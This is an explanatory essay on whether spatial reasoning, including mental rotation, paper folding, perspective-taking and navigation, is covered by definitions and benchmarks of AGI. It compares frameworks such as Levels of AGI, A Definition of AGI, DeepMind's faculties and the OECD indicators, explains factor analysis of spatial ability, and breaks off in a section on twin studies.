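# Whether spatial reasoning belongs in definitions of expert-level general AI

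## What is spatial reasoning, and why does it matter to a definition of AGI?

Spatial reasoning is thinking about shapes, positions, orientations and routes, and how they change when something moves. Psychologists call the underlying capacity spatial ability. *Game-Based Assessment of Spatial Cognition Across a Wide Age Range* gives the examples of getting furniture through a doorway, finding a parked car, and picking another way home when roadworks close the usual street. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about how wide the range must be and whether to compare AI with ordinary adults or with experts. Few say whether the range includes spatial reasoning.

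Spatial reasoning matters to a definition of AGI because an AI system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. A system might prove theorems and write software as well as leading professionals do, yet be unable to tell which of four drawings show the same figure, built from cubes, after it has been rotated. Taken literally, that system does not match people on "all cognitive tasks", because psychologists count mental rotation as a cognitive task. But people often get such items wrong too, so a single mistake is not enough to rule the system out. Whether it meets the definition depends on how low its score is, whose scores it is compared with, and whether strength in other abilities can make up for it.

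Real systems in late 2026 are more uneven than this invented one. In *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about how objects are arranged in scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled accuracy of a group of people in every category of question about real scenes. On simulated scenes, though, people beat all the off-the-shelf models. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

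A milestone definition is a stated test or threshold that decides whether a forecast event has happened. Forecasters need one because nobody can score a date attached to a vague event. If one forecaster gives even odds of AGI by 2030 and another gives 10%, someone has to be able to look at the systems of 2030 and say whether the event occurred. The definition must therefore fix the tasks, the comparison group and the passing score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that the present ambiguity feeds subjective claims and makes progress hard to track. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, likewise argue that the lack of a concrete definition obscures the distance between current AI and human cognition. Two forecasters may agree on every capability that systems will have in 2030 and still give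 different dates for AGI because only one of them requires mental rotation, as in the block figures.

### Seeing, reasoning and moving

Discussions of "spatial" AI often conflate visual perception, spatial reasoning and physical action. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks boxes in a warehouse. The robot needs visual perception, the extraction of information from an image, to tell the boxes apart. It needs spatial reasoning and some physics to infer that hidden boxes are supporting the visible ones and to judge whether the stack will hold. Then it has to move an arm, which is physical action. A failure at any of these stages can look much the same to an observer.

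In their list of human cognitive abilities, Burnell and colleagues put visual perception under perception, spatial problem solving under problem solving, and motor control under the generation of outputs. But the categories still overlap. The list counts depth perception and locating objects in a scene as perception, memory for where things were as memory, and mentally rotating an image as an example of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in the mind.

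The best evidence that spatial reasoning is not a form of seeing comes from touch. In *Mental Rotation of Digitally-Rendered Haptic Objects*, Tivadar and colleagues had sighted people feel simulated letters on a tablet and decide whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. The letters were at four angles, so people had to rotate them mentally, and they could. *Mental Rotation of Digitally-Rendered Haptic Objects by the Visually-Impaired* found that visually impaired people can also mentally rotate objects they feel. Vision does seem to help spatial reasoning develop. In *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability*, people felt a cut solid and picked out the shape of the cut, and those blind from early life were substantially less accurate.

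Something similar happens inside AI models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models by showing them two views of an object built from coloured blocks and asking how many blocks of each colour it had. One open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, got every count right for 3% of the objects. A probe, a small program trained to read the visual features on their way into the model's language component, recovered the exact counts for 65%. The information was in the visual features, but the model mostly failed to use it. A trained probe may extract information stored in a form the model can't easily use, so this is evidence about where the failure lies, not a full explanation.

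How many failures count as spatial depends on how an author defines "spatial". *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inference about things not directly visible and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But its perception category includes scale, geometry, facing direction and spatial alignment, much of which a psychologist might classify as spatial ability.

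Physical action is easier to separate from spatial reasoning. Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so they don't require motor control. They still cover judging whether a piano will go round a landing, which someone can do from a floor plan. *The relationship between spatial ability self-efficacy and visualization performance* lists architectural design, surgery and advanced mathematics among the fields that draw on spatial ability, and of these only surgery requires physical action. The classic tests of spatial ability forbid physical help. People taking the perspective-taking test described below may not turn the booklet or mark the diagram, because doing so would replace some of the mental work the test measures. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks therefore includes spatial reasoning unless it explicitly excludes it.

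### Mental rotation

A common definition of spatial ability, quoted in *Assessing STEM differentiation needs based on spatial ability and engagement*, is "skill in representing, transforming, generating, and recalling symbolic, non-linguistic information". Researchers do not fully agree on how many kinds of spatial ability there are. According to *The developmental trajectories of spatial skills in middle childhood*, one well-supported scheme classifies skills by whether they concern a single object or the relations between several, and by whether they involve movement. The tests below all involve movement, either within an object (mental rotation and paper folding) or of the viewer among objects (perspective-taking and navigation).

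Mental rotation means judging whether two objects shown from different angles are the same shape. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, introduced the standard figures for testing it. Each figure consists of ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings and pulled one lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and another if they did not. In half the pairs, the shapes were the same but their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one figure was a rotated mirror image of the other, so that no distinctive feature would reveal the difference.

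The subjects made errors on only 3.2% of trials, and the interesting measure was response time. For matching pairs, the average response took about one second when the drawings had the same orientation. It rose in a straight line with the angle, at roughly 60 degrees per second, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The line was nearly the same whether the figure turned in the plane of the page or in depth, although a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. All the subjects reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other, and the times fit their account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics thought that people compare the figures piece by piece, and others doubted that mental images were involved at all.

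Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, built a paper test from the same figures. Each of its 20 items has a target and four other drawings, two of which show the target from another angle. People get three minutes for each half of the test and score a point only when they mark both correct drawings. This rule reduces the gain from guessing, as *The link between mental rotation ability and basic numerical representations* explains. Someone who guesses throughout can expect about 3.3 points, since only one of the six possible pairs in each item is correct. Vandenberg and Kuse found that scores were stable on retesting (a correlation of 0.83) and correlated strongly with other tests of spatial visualization but hardly at all with verbal ability. Some groups score so high that the test can't distinguish between their members,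 so the *Vandenberg & Kuse Mental Rotation Test (Redrawn version)* has 24 items.

A good score on a mental rotation test does not show how a person got it. In *Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking* (Hegarty, 2017), 47 undergraduates thought aloud as they worked through half of the items. Nearly all of them described rotating the figures, but they used about two strategies per item on average. Twenty counted cubes, and thirteen compared overall shapes. If the two end arms were parallel in the target but at right angles in a candidate, for example, they could rule out the candidate without rotating anything. Those thirteen tended to score higher. The shortcut works because half the wrong answers in the paper test are differently built figures, whereas all of Shepard and Metzler's were mirror images.

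### Paper folding

Spatial visualization means manipulating a shape in the mind over several steps. The usual test is the *Paper Folding Test-Vz-2-BRACE*. Drawings show someone folding a square sheet and punching one or two holes through all the layers. The test taker then picks, from five options, the pattern of holes in the unfolded sheet. The test has two parts of three minutes each.

Here is an item of the same type in words. Divide a square sheet into four columns, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and four rows, numbered 1 to 4 from the top. Fold the left half onto the right half, so that column 1 lies on column 4 and column 2 on column 3. Then fold the top row of both layers down onto row 2. Punch one hole through all the layers at column 4, row 2, and unfold the sheet. Where are the holes?

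- A: two holes, in row 2 of columns 1 and 4
- B: four holes, in rows 1 and 2 of columns 1 and 4
- C: four holes, in rows 2 and 3 of columns 1 and 4
- D: four holes, in rows 1 and 2 of columns 2 and 3
- E: two holes, in rows 1 and 2 of column 4

The answer is B. Undoing the second fold first adds a matching hole in row 1, directly above the hole in row 2. Undoing the first fold then adds a matching hole in column 1 for each of these. Forgetting the second fold leads to A, and forgetting the first leads to E. C results from folding the sheet across the middle instead of along the top row.

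A solver can also answer this item without a mental picture. The first fold replaces column *c* with 5 − *c*, the second replaces row 1 with row 2, and the solver then only has to keep track of the coordinates. This method fits poorly with the word "non-linguistic" in the definition above, and raises the question of whether a language model that manipulates coordinates is doing spatial reasoning at all. Burnell and colleagues would judge the model by what it accomplishes, not how, which seems the workable rule for a milestone, since people also solve such items in more than one way. The researchers add that people in the comparison group should have the same tools as the machine, which matters here because a person with a sheet of paper and a hole punch would find the folding test very easy.

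### Viewpoints and routes

Perspective-taking is working out how a scene looks from another position. In the *Perspective Taking/Spatial Orientation Test* (Hegarty, Kozhevnikov and Waller, 2022), people see a picture of several objects, including a flower, a tree and a cat. They imagine standing at the flower and facing the tree, then draw an arrow on a blank circle to show the direction of the cat. They have five minutes for 12 items.

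The Spatial Orientation Test score is an average error in degrees, so lower is better. The Hegarty Lab's *How to score the Spatial Orientation Test* (2020) tells the marker to measure the smaller angle between the drawn arrow and the correct one, then average over the items. If the correct direction is 350 degrees and the arrow points to 20, the error is 30. Random arrows would average 90 degrees, and an unfinished item counts as 90. *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling* collects several reasons to distinguish perspective-taking, in which a person imagines moving themselves, from mental rotation, in which they imagine moving the object. The two tend to differ in difficulty, activate different brain areas and develop along different paths in childhood.

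Navigation takes place in larger spaces, which can't be seen in full from any single view. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted the usual human tasks for AI. The model watches a video walkthrough of an environment, then must give the direction and distance from one landmark to others, choose the correct sketch map, retrace the route, and find a shortcut that the video never showed. Another version presents the surroundings as rows of text characters instead of images, which removes most of the visual perception from the task. People can also be assessed with a questionnaire, the *Santa Barbara Sense of Direction (SBSOD)* scale, but it relies on self-report and would be a poor way to assess a machine.

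### Scores against people

Spatial reasoning tests are scored in different units, such as seconds, correct items out of 20 or degrees of error, so testers compare a system's results with people's. A human baseline is the score of a stated sample of people on the same test under stated conditions. A system's percentile is the share of that sample that scores lower than it does. Burnell and colleagues propose using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and response format as the system.

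Test conditions can change the human baseline considerably. Hegarty's students averaged 12.1 out of 20 on the rotation test, but they got 4.8 out of ten on the first half, which was timed, and 7.3 on the second, which was not. A machine that got six out of ten would be above the student average on the first half and below it on the second. Small samples also make the baseline less certain. The block-counting study put human accuracy at 93.3%, but each of its 30 volunteers answered only one question per task, so that figure represents 28 correct answers. The usual 95% interval for that result runs from about 79% to 98%.

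Testing for expert level requires yet another sample, because the score of the median adult with a secondary education does not show how architects or surgeons would do on the same items. Anyone setting an expert threshold has to specify which experts it refers to.

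## Do current definitions of AGI include spatial reasoning?

No widely cited definition of AGI seems to exclude spatial reasoning, though most don't mention it. Some exclude physical action, but that is a separate matter. Definitions built for testing are the most likely to name spatial reasoning as something to measure. Definitions that refer to "cognitive tasks" or "work" include it by implication, but usually allow a system to fail some tasks. A few set a target, such as a level of profit, and don't mention abilities at all. The phrase "all cognitive tasks" covers spatial reasoning but doesn't necessarily give it much weight. A prominent 2025 framework scores AI systems out of 100 and gives about four points to abilities that are clearly spatial.

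### Cognitive tasks

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI in their field, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. People can typically work out whether a sofa will go through a doorway, so this takes in spatial reasoning. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, review nine definitions and complain that this one leaves open which tasks and which people it means. (Legg is one of the paper's authors.)

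Later versions of the same idea specify what share of cognitive tasks a system must perform. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a system that reaches human level or better across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

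The definitions that let a system miss a small share of tasks don't list the tasks, so nobody can work out whether spatial reasoning falls within that share. The answer depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Suppose mental rotation, paper folding, perspective-taking and route-finding are four entries in a list of a thousand. A system that fails only those four has done 99.6% of the list. If the list instead contains every occasion on which somebody reads a plan, fits a part or chooses a route, the same system might fail a large share of it. Legg and Goertzel's definition has no such allowance, so failing any task that people can typically do would seem to count against the system.

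Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest use of the term, is also hard to meet without spatial reasoning. It covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It is hard to imagine running either kind of operation without reading a map or a layout.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, drop the word "cognitive" and define superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. They consider AGI too vague a goalpost for policy, because an AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, or master calculus before it learns to drive. Folding and driving both combine spatial reasoning with physical skill. It is unclear from these examples whether a system that could plan every fold and lacked only hands would still fall short.

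### Valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, spatial reasoning matters only as far as jobs require it, and O*NET, the US occupational database, rates how much each occupation does. The word "most" allows a system to fall short on some work and still qualify, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones.

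If OpenAI's charter covers physical work, it includes plumbing, surgery and construction, which all require judging how things fit together. Otherwise, spatial reasoning enters mainly through desk work such as engineering and design. Morris and colleagues lean towards excluding physical work because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that seems weak evidence about the meaning of a text written three years earlier.

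METR reserves the term "AGI" for AI that can do "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as experts do, even on complex projects that last for months. Its overview never mentions spatial ability, but METR expects AGI to be able to automate product design and engineering, among other fields. A months-long engineering project usually includes steps where someone has to picture how parts fit together. A system that automates the whole project must complete those steps, though it might calculate coordinates in design software instead of picturing the parts.

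Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including engineering. It has the interfaces available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

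The list of interfaces doesn't require spatial reasoning, even though video shows layouts and a mouse can operate drawing software. A system can accept video of a room and still misjudge where the door is in relation to the window. Any need for spatial reasoning comes from the fields the definition covers, and Amodei asks for most of them, not all.

### Definitions by outcome

Some definitions of AGI set economic targets and list no abilities. METR lists two of these: $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly used between themselves, and 10% growth in world output, which Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has suggested. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" asks an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A system with weak spatial reasoning could meet any of these targets if the weakness did not cost too much money. *A Definition of AGI*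 (Hendrycks et al.) rejects such measures because a narrow technology can also be lucrative, and gives the iPhone as an example.

The original Turing test allows questions about spatial reasoning but does not require them. A judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The judge could ask, for example, how many holes a folded and punched sheet of paper would have once unfolded.

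### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional, formerly called Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems as narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. An Expert AGI performs at or above the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks. The paper argues that physical abilities add to a system's generality but should not be a prerequisite for AGI.

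Spatial reasoning is not part of the classification scheme in "Levels of AGI," by Morris and colleagues. The paper later lists it, along with mathematical and logical reasoning and social intelligence, among the abilities a future AGI benchmark should measure. Morris and colleagues don't build the benchmark, and they leave open which tasks it should include, what proportion a system must pass, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. Their example of a task that might be compulsory is metacognition, not spatial reasoning.

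Morris and colleagues give two rules of thumb, which can conflict when a system has one conspicuous gap. A tester can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. To show that it *is* one, the tester may rely on its passing a majority of the benchmark, since any remaining failures should be too specialised to matter in practice. A system that passes everything except mental rotation and paper folding fails by the first rule and probably passes by the second. They expect the eventual pass mark to be a very high percentage but not 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent.

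It is also unclear which adults count as "skilled" at spatial reasoning. Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Almost every adult can mentally rotate a shape to some degree. The 90th percentile could therefore mean the top tenth of nearly all adults, or of people who use the skill at work, such as architects. The second standard is presumably much harder to meet.

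The choice of test items is also open. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, and they warn that many psychological tests may not be valid for machines. A tester who followed this advice might replace the cube figures with floor plans and assembly drawings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. They propose five levels for AI agents, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. On such a scale, a gap in spatial reasoning could lower a system's rating without requiring a decision on whether the system is general.

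### Four points in a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* comes closest to giving an actual score. Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical model of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between scores on many tests. Their framework has ten broad abilities worth ten points each. They don't give extra weight to solving novel problems, even though people's scores for that ability strongly predict their scores on other tests, because the same correlation may not hold for AI.

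Visual processing is one of the ten domains. Its points are divided among perception (4), generating images and video (3), visual reasoning (2) and spatial scanning (1), so most of them are for recognising and producing pictures. Visual reasoning includes mental rotation and mental folding. Spatial navigation memory, worth one point, is listed under working memory. Three further items are spatial only if the term is defined broadly.

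| Item in the framework | Broad ability | Points | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Visual processing | 2 | Pick the net that can't fold into a given cube |
| Spatial scanning | Visual processing | 1 | Find a path to the centre of a maze |
| Spatial navigation memory | Working memory | 1 | After a video of a kitchen, say where the stove is for someone facing the window |
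| Geometry | Mathematical ability | 2 | Find the distance from a cube's centre to its base, given its volume |
| Design recall | Long-term memory storage | 1 | Reproduce a blueprint seen 48 hours earlier |
| Visual transformation | Working memory | 1 | Remove a dock and a bird from a photograph |

The top three rows add up to 4 points, and all six add up to 8. Even 4 is a little generous, since the scanning items include finding Waldo in a crowd and counting the fingers on a hand, which require little spatial reasoning. Geometry is also doubtful, because a solver can use arithmetic alone. For example, a cube with a volume of 8 has sides of 2, so the distance is 1.

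The visual reasoning points also depend on more than spatial skill. A system earns both points only if it is proficient at every skill in the group, and otherwise earns neither. The skills are recognizing a whole figure from fragments, rotation, folding, judging how objects should move in a scene, and reading charts and figures. Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks of 80% on five benchmarks, including one by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that contains the navigation tasks described earlier. Another tests whether a system can read clock faces, so a system that rotated shapes perfectly but misread clocks would get nothing. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored zero for visual reasoning and 57 in total, but the zero did not show which of these skills it lacked.

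Some of the framework's classifications are debatable. In CHC theory, paper-folding tests measure the narrow ability called visualization. But Hendrycks and colleagues relate visualization to their visual transformation item, which they test by having the system edit or complete pictures. They relate the group containing the folding items to other narrow abilities, such as estimating lengths. Someone revising the framework could reasonably move a point or two. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and recommend reporting a system's whole profile alongside its total score.

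Although spatial reasoning counts for only four points, Hendrycks and colleagues equate AGI with a score of 100%, so on a strict reading a system needs those points as much as any others. It could do without them only if a total in the nineties were treated as close enough.

### Five places and no faculty

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their March 2026 framework from Google DeepMind lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Spatial reasoning is not one of them, and the framework does not weight the faculties.

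Spatial abilities appear in five main places in the appendix, under four of the faculties. Perception includes locating objects in a scene. Executive functions include mental rotation, as an example of working memory. Memory includes remembering where objects were in a specific event, and spatial knowledge, which counts as common sense. Problem solving includes "spatial problem solving", or reasoning about objects' positions, orientations and movements.

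The last of these comes closest to spatial reasoning as psychologists understand it. Burnell and colleagues put it under commonsense problem solving, along with reasoning about time, causes and basic physics. That category suits getting a sofa through a doorway better than the work of an architect or a crystallographer, whose spatial problems require much more than everyday understanding.

Spreading spatial reasoning across the framework could hide a weakness in it. Burnell and colleagues want a score for each faculty, and they say the simplest method is to aggregate the results of all the tasks within it. Spatial problem solving is one of four parts of common sense, which is one of five branches of problem solving. If a tester weighted the entries equally at each step, spatial problem solving would make up a twentieth of the problem-solving score. A system could do badly on it and still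 beat the median person on all ten faculties, the profile that Burnell and colleagues associate with performing well in many real-world settings. They believe that a significant weakness in any one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. A spatial weakness could have the same practical effect without showing up as a weak faculty.

Their testing method provides some protection because it uses tasks that isolate specific abilities, so single-task results would show a gap in spatial reasoning even if the ten-faculty chart did not. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the tester including enough spatial tasks and publishing their results separately.

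Burnell and colleagues note in a footnote that a system may not need to perceive every modality (type of input, such as images or sound) to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps. Because the footnote concerns perception, it would exempt a text-only system from image-based tests but not from spatial reasoning, which can also be tested in text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this by laying out an environment as rows of characters. In practice, perception and reasoning may be hard to separate, since the standard human tests of spatial ability consist mostly of drawings.

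### The OECD's indicators

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in trial form, compare AI with human skills on nine scales of five levels each: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. They don't define AGI, but they serve a similar purpose. Three of the scales concern seeing or acting in physical space, so the indicators have a wider scope than most AGI definitions, but none of the scales is specifically for spatial reasoning.

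Several of the other scales include spatial content. Reasoning about spatial relationships appears at level 2 of the problem-solving scale, alongside reasoning about time. The vision scale draws on geometric analysis. Robots at level 2 of the manipulation scale have trouble rotating an object to a precise angle or sliding it into a tight spot, while those at level 5 can put objects into complex orientations as well as a skilled person. The social scale's level 5 examples include describing a scene from another person's perspective, although that may refer to the person's opinions and feelings as much as to where they are standing.

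This arrangement has a drawback for assessing spatial reasoning, because the manipulation scale gives a robot the same rating whether it misjudged a gap or has a clumsy gripper. The OECD also notes that commonsense reasoning about objects in space remains a challenge for AI, but it does so in discussing problem solving, where no level depends on that ability alone.

### Whom the machine has to match

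Even if all definitions of AGI included spatial reasoning, they would require different levels of skill, because their comparison groups range from people who finished secondary school to the best person alive.

| Definition or framework | Comparison group | Breadth | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Ten faculties, no pass mark | Named, in scattered places |
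| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities, 100 points | Named, about 4 points |
| Morris and colleagues, Expert level | 90th percentile of adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Named as something to test |
| OECD | Human skills, up to full human ability at level 5 | Nine scales, including physical ones | Inside other scales |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", level unstated | Most economically valuable work | Implied |
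| METR | Experts | Vast majority of non-physical work | Implied |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Implied |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Implied |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Implied |

Most frameworks that name spatial reasoning compare the machine with ordinary or educated adults, while definitions that require top-expert performance only imply it. Morris and colleagues are the main exception, but they have no benchmark. The definitions most relevant to expert-level AI therefore give testers the least help with measuring spatial ability, since they provide no test items, comparison sample or score.

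Hendrycks and colleagues do provide scores, but in this area the scores are only loosely tied to how an educated adult would perform. For puzzles that test whether a system can discover rules, they award points by the system's percentile among people, with cut-offs at the 50th and 90th. For visual reasoning, they use a fixed threshold of 80%. They label some of their other thresholds as human-level, such as 86% on a logic test, but not this one. An educated adult might score well above 80% on some of the five benchmarks and below it on others.

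At the top of the range, a system can't significantly outperform all humans on a mental rotation test if some people already get every item right. It could only answer faster or take a harder test that nobody has yet given to people. Burnell and colleagues face a milder form of this problem when they ask what it would take to match almost anyone in their sample. They use the 99th percentile instead of the highest score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

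## Is spatial ability a separate part of human intelligence?

Spatial ability is partly separate from the rest of human intelligence. People who do well on one spatial test tend to do well on others, more so than their general ability would predict, but they also tend to do well on verbal and numerical tests. How separate spatial ability looks depends on the tests, the people taking them, and how researchers measure other abilities. Most of the evidence comes from factor analysis, the same method that produced the list of abilities behind the 100-point definition of AGI.

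### How factor analysis works

A factor is a dimension that researchers infer from how scores on many tests rise and fall together. They give the same people a set of tests and calculate the correlation between the scores on each pair, which is 1 if the scores move in exact step and 0 if they are unrelated. Then they look for a small number of factors that would produce those correlations. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If two tests have only one factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on that factor.

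Suppose several hundred people take three verbal tests (vocabulary, reading and verbal analogies) and three spatial tests (mental rotation, paper folding and perspective-taking). Any two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, and so do any two spatial tests, but a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only 0.3.

A single factor can't produce these correlations. For the verbal tests to correlate 0.6 with each other, each needs a loading of about 0.77, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. The spatial tests would then need loadings of about 0.39 to correlate 0.3 with the verbal ones. But then two spatial tests would correlate only 0.15 with each other, not 0.6. The single-factor model with the smallest squared errors gives all six tests a loading of 0.65, which would make every pair correlate 0.42.

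Two factors solve the problem. If each verbal test has a loading of 0.77 on a verbal factor and each spatial test has the same loading on a spatial factor, tests within each group correlate at about 0.6. The correlation between a verbal and a spatial test is the product of their loadings, also about 0.6, times the correlation between the two factors, so it is about 0.3 if the factors correlate at 0.5.

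| Pair of tests | Actual correlation | One factor | Two factors correlating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verbal | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Both spatial | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| One of each | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

In this example, spatial ability is separable from verbal ability but not independent of it. A model without a spatial factor predicts the wrong correlations, but independent factors would have zero correlation. Someone at the 84th percentile in verbal ability would be at about the 69th percentile in spatial ability, on average.

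Because the two factors correlate, researchers often add a higher-level general factor, *g*. If both factors load equally on *g*, each loading is about 0.71, and *g* accounts for half of the differences between people on the spatial factor. For a single test such as paper folding, 30% of the variance (the spread of people's scores) then comes from *g*, 30% from spatial ability apart from *g*, and 40% from measurement error and anything specific to that test.

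### A century of test batteries

Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904 to explain why scores on mental tests tend to correlate. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone argued instead for several "primary mental abilities", including space, number and verbal comprehension. He later found that these abilities themselves correlate, so *g* could still exist as a more general ability above them.

By the end of the century, researchers had factor-analysed hundreds of test batteries, often with different methods. Carroll (1993), in *Human Cognitive Abilities*, reanalysed more than 460 of these data sets and arrived at a hierarchy of three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. One of the broad abilities was visual perception. He found five main narrow abilities in this area:

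- visualization, as in paper folding
- spatial relations, or rotating simple figures quickly
- closure speed, or recognising an incomplete picture
- closure flexibility, or finding a given shape hidden in a larger pattern
- perceptual speed, or quickly comparing or finding symbols

Only the first two are clearly spatial in the sense that they involve transforming something in the mind. Carroll wrote in the chapter *Abilities in the Domain of Visual Perception* that research had often led to "contradictory and confusing conclusions" about which abilities exist and how to measure them.

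Later work has not fully settled the list of spatial factors. Burton and Fogarty, in *The factor structure of visual imagery*, gave 26 ability tests to 213 people and also found five correlated spatial factors, but theirs included visual memory, and they could not separate perceptual speed from closure flexibility. *R-Cube-SR Test* reports that the usual tests give weak support for treating visualization and spatial relations as distinct, and that tests meant to measure spatial relations correlate only 0.34 to 0.62 with each other.

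Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory merged Carroll's hierarchy with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had also identified a visual ability. In CHC theory, this broad ability is called visual processing, or Gv. CHC theory is now the prevailing framework in intelligence testing, which is partly why people who want to define AGI borrow from it.

The verbal-perceptual-image rotation (VPR) model, the main rival to CHC theory, gives spatial ability a more prominent place. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard derived it from 42 tests taken by 436 adults. *Cognitive abilities independent of IQ correlate with regional brain structure* (Johnson, Jung and colleagues, 2007) describes the model as placing *g* above three very broad abilities: verbal, perceptual and image rotation. Below those are eight more specialised abilities. Mental rotation, which CHC theory treats as a small part of visual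 processing, is thus one of the model's three main branches of intelligence.

In *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT*, Major, Johnson and Deary (2012) compared the two models and an extended version of the Cattell-Horn model, using data from a nationally representative study of American high school students in 1960. They divided the students into eight samples by sex and school year and compared the models on one set of 37 tests and another of 22. The VPR model fitted best every time. This is good evidence, though Johnson helped devise the VPR model, and all the data came from one country and one year. Major (2013), in *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests*, warns that hierarchical models depend to some extent on which tests are used and who takes them.

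### A trade-off between words and rotation

Johnson and Bouchard also removed the effect of *g* from people's scores and found that those who were relatively good at image rotation tended to be relatively poor at verbal tests.

Some of this trade-off may be due to arithmetic. If someone takes only two tests and the researcher subtracts the person's average from each score, a positive remainder on one always comes with an equal negative remainder on the other. With 42 tests the effect is much weaker, but it doesn't disappear.

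Johnson and colleagues looked for physical signs of the trade-off in brain scans of 45 people. They scored each person by subtracting their vocabulary score from their score on block design, a test of copying patterns with blocks, and dividing by IQ. The result was almost unrelated to IQ. For example, the person with the highest IQ, 155, scored −1.3, and one of the people with the lowest, 90, scored −1.1. People who leaned towards rotation had more grey matter in some regions, and people who leaned towards words had more in others. But the sample was small, the statistical threshold did not correct for the many regions tested, and Johnson and colleagues call the study exploratory.

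Their explanation of how general intelligence (*g*) and specific abilities interact is more useful here. They compare specific abilities to tools and general intelligence to the skill of the person using them. Someone with high general intelligence but little talent for mental rotation might work out a method and do as well on a rotation test as someone less intelligent who rotates images easily. This fits the mix of strategies Hegarty's students described on the rotation test.

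### The twin studies

The largest recent studies of whether spatial ability is one thing or many used British twins from the Twins Early Development Study. Researchers can use twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is due to genetic differences. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Doubling the amount by which the correlation between identical twins' scores exceeds the correlation between fraternal twins' scores gives a rough estimate of heritability.

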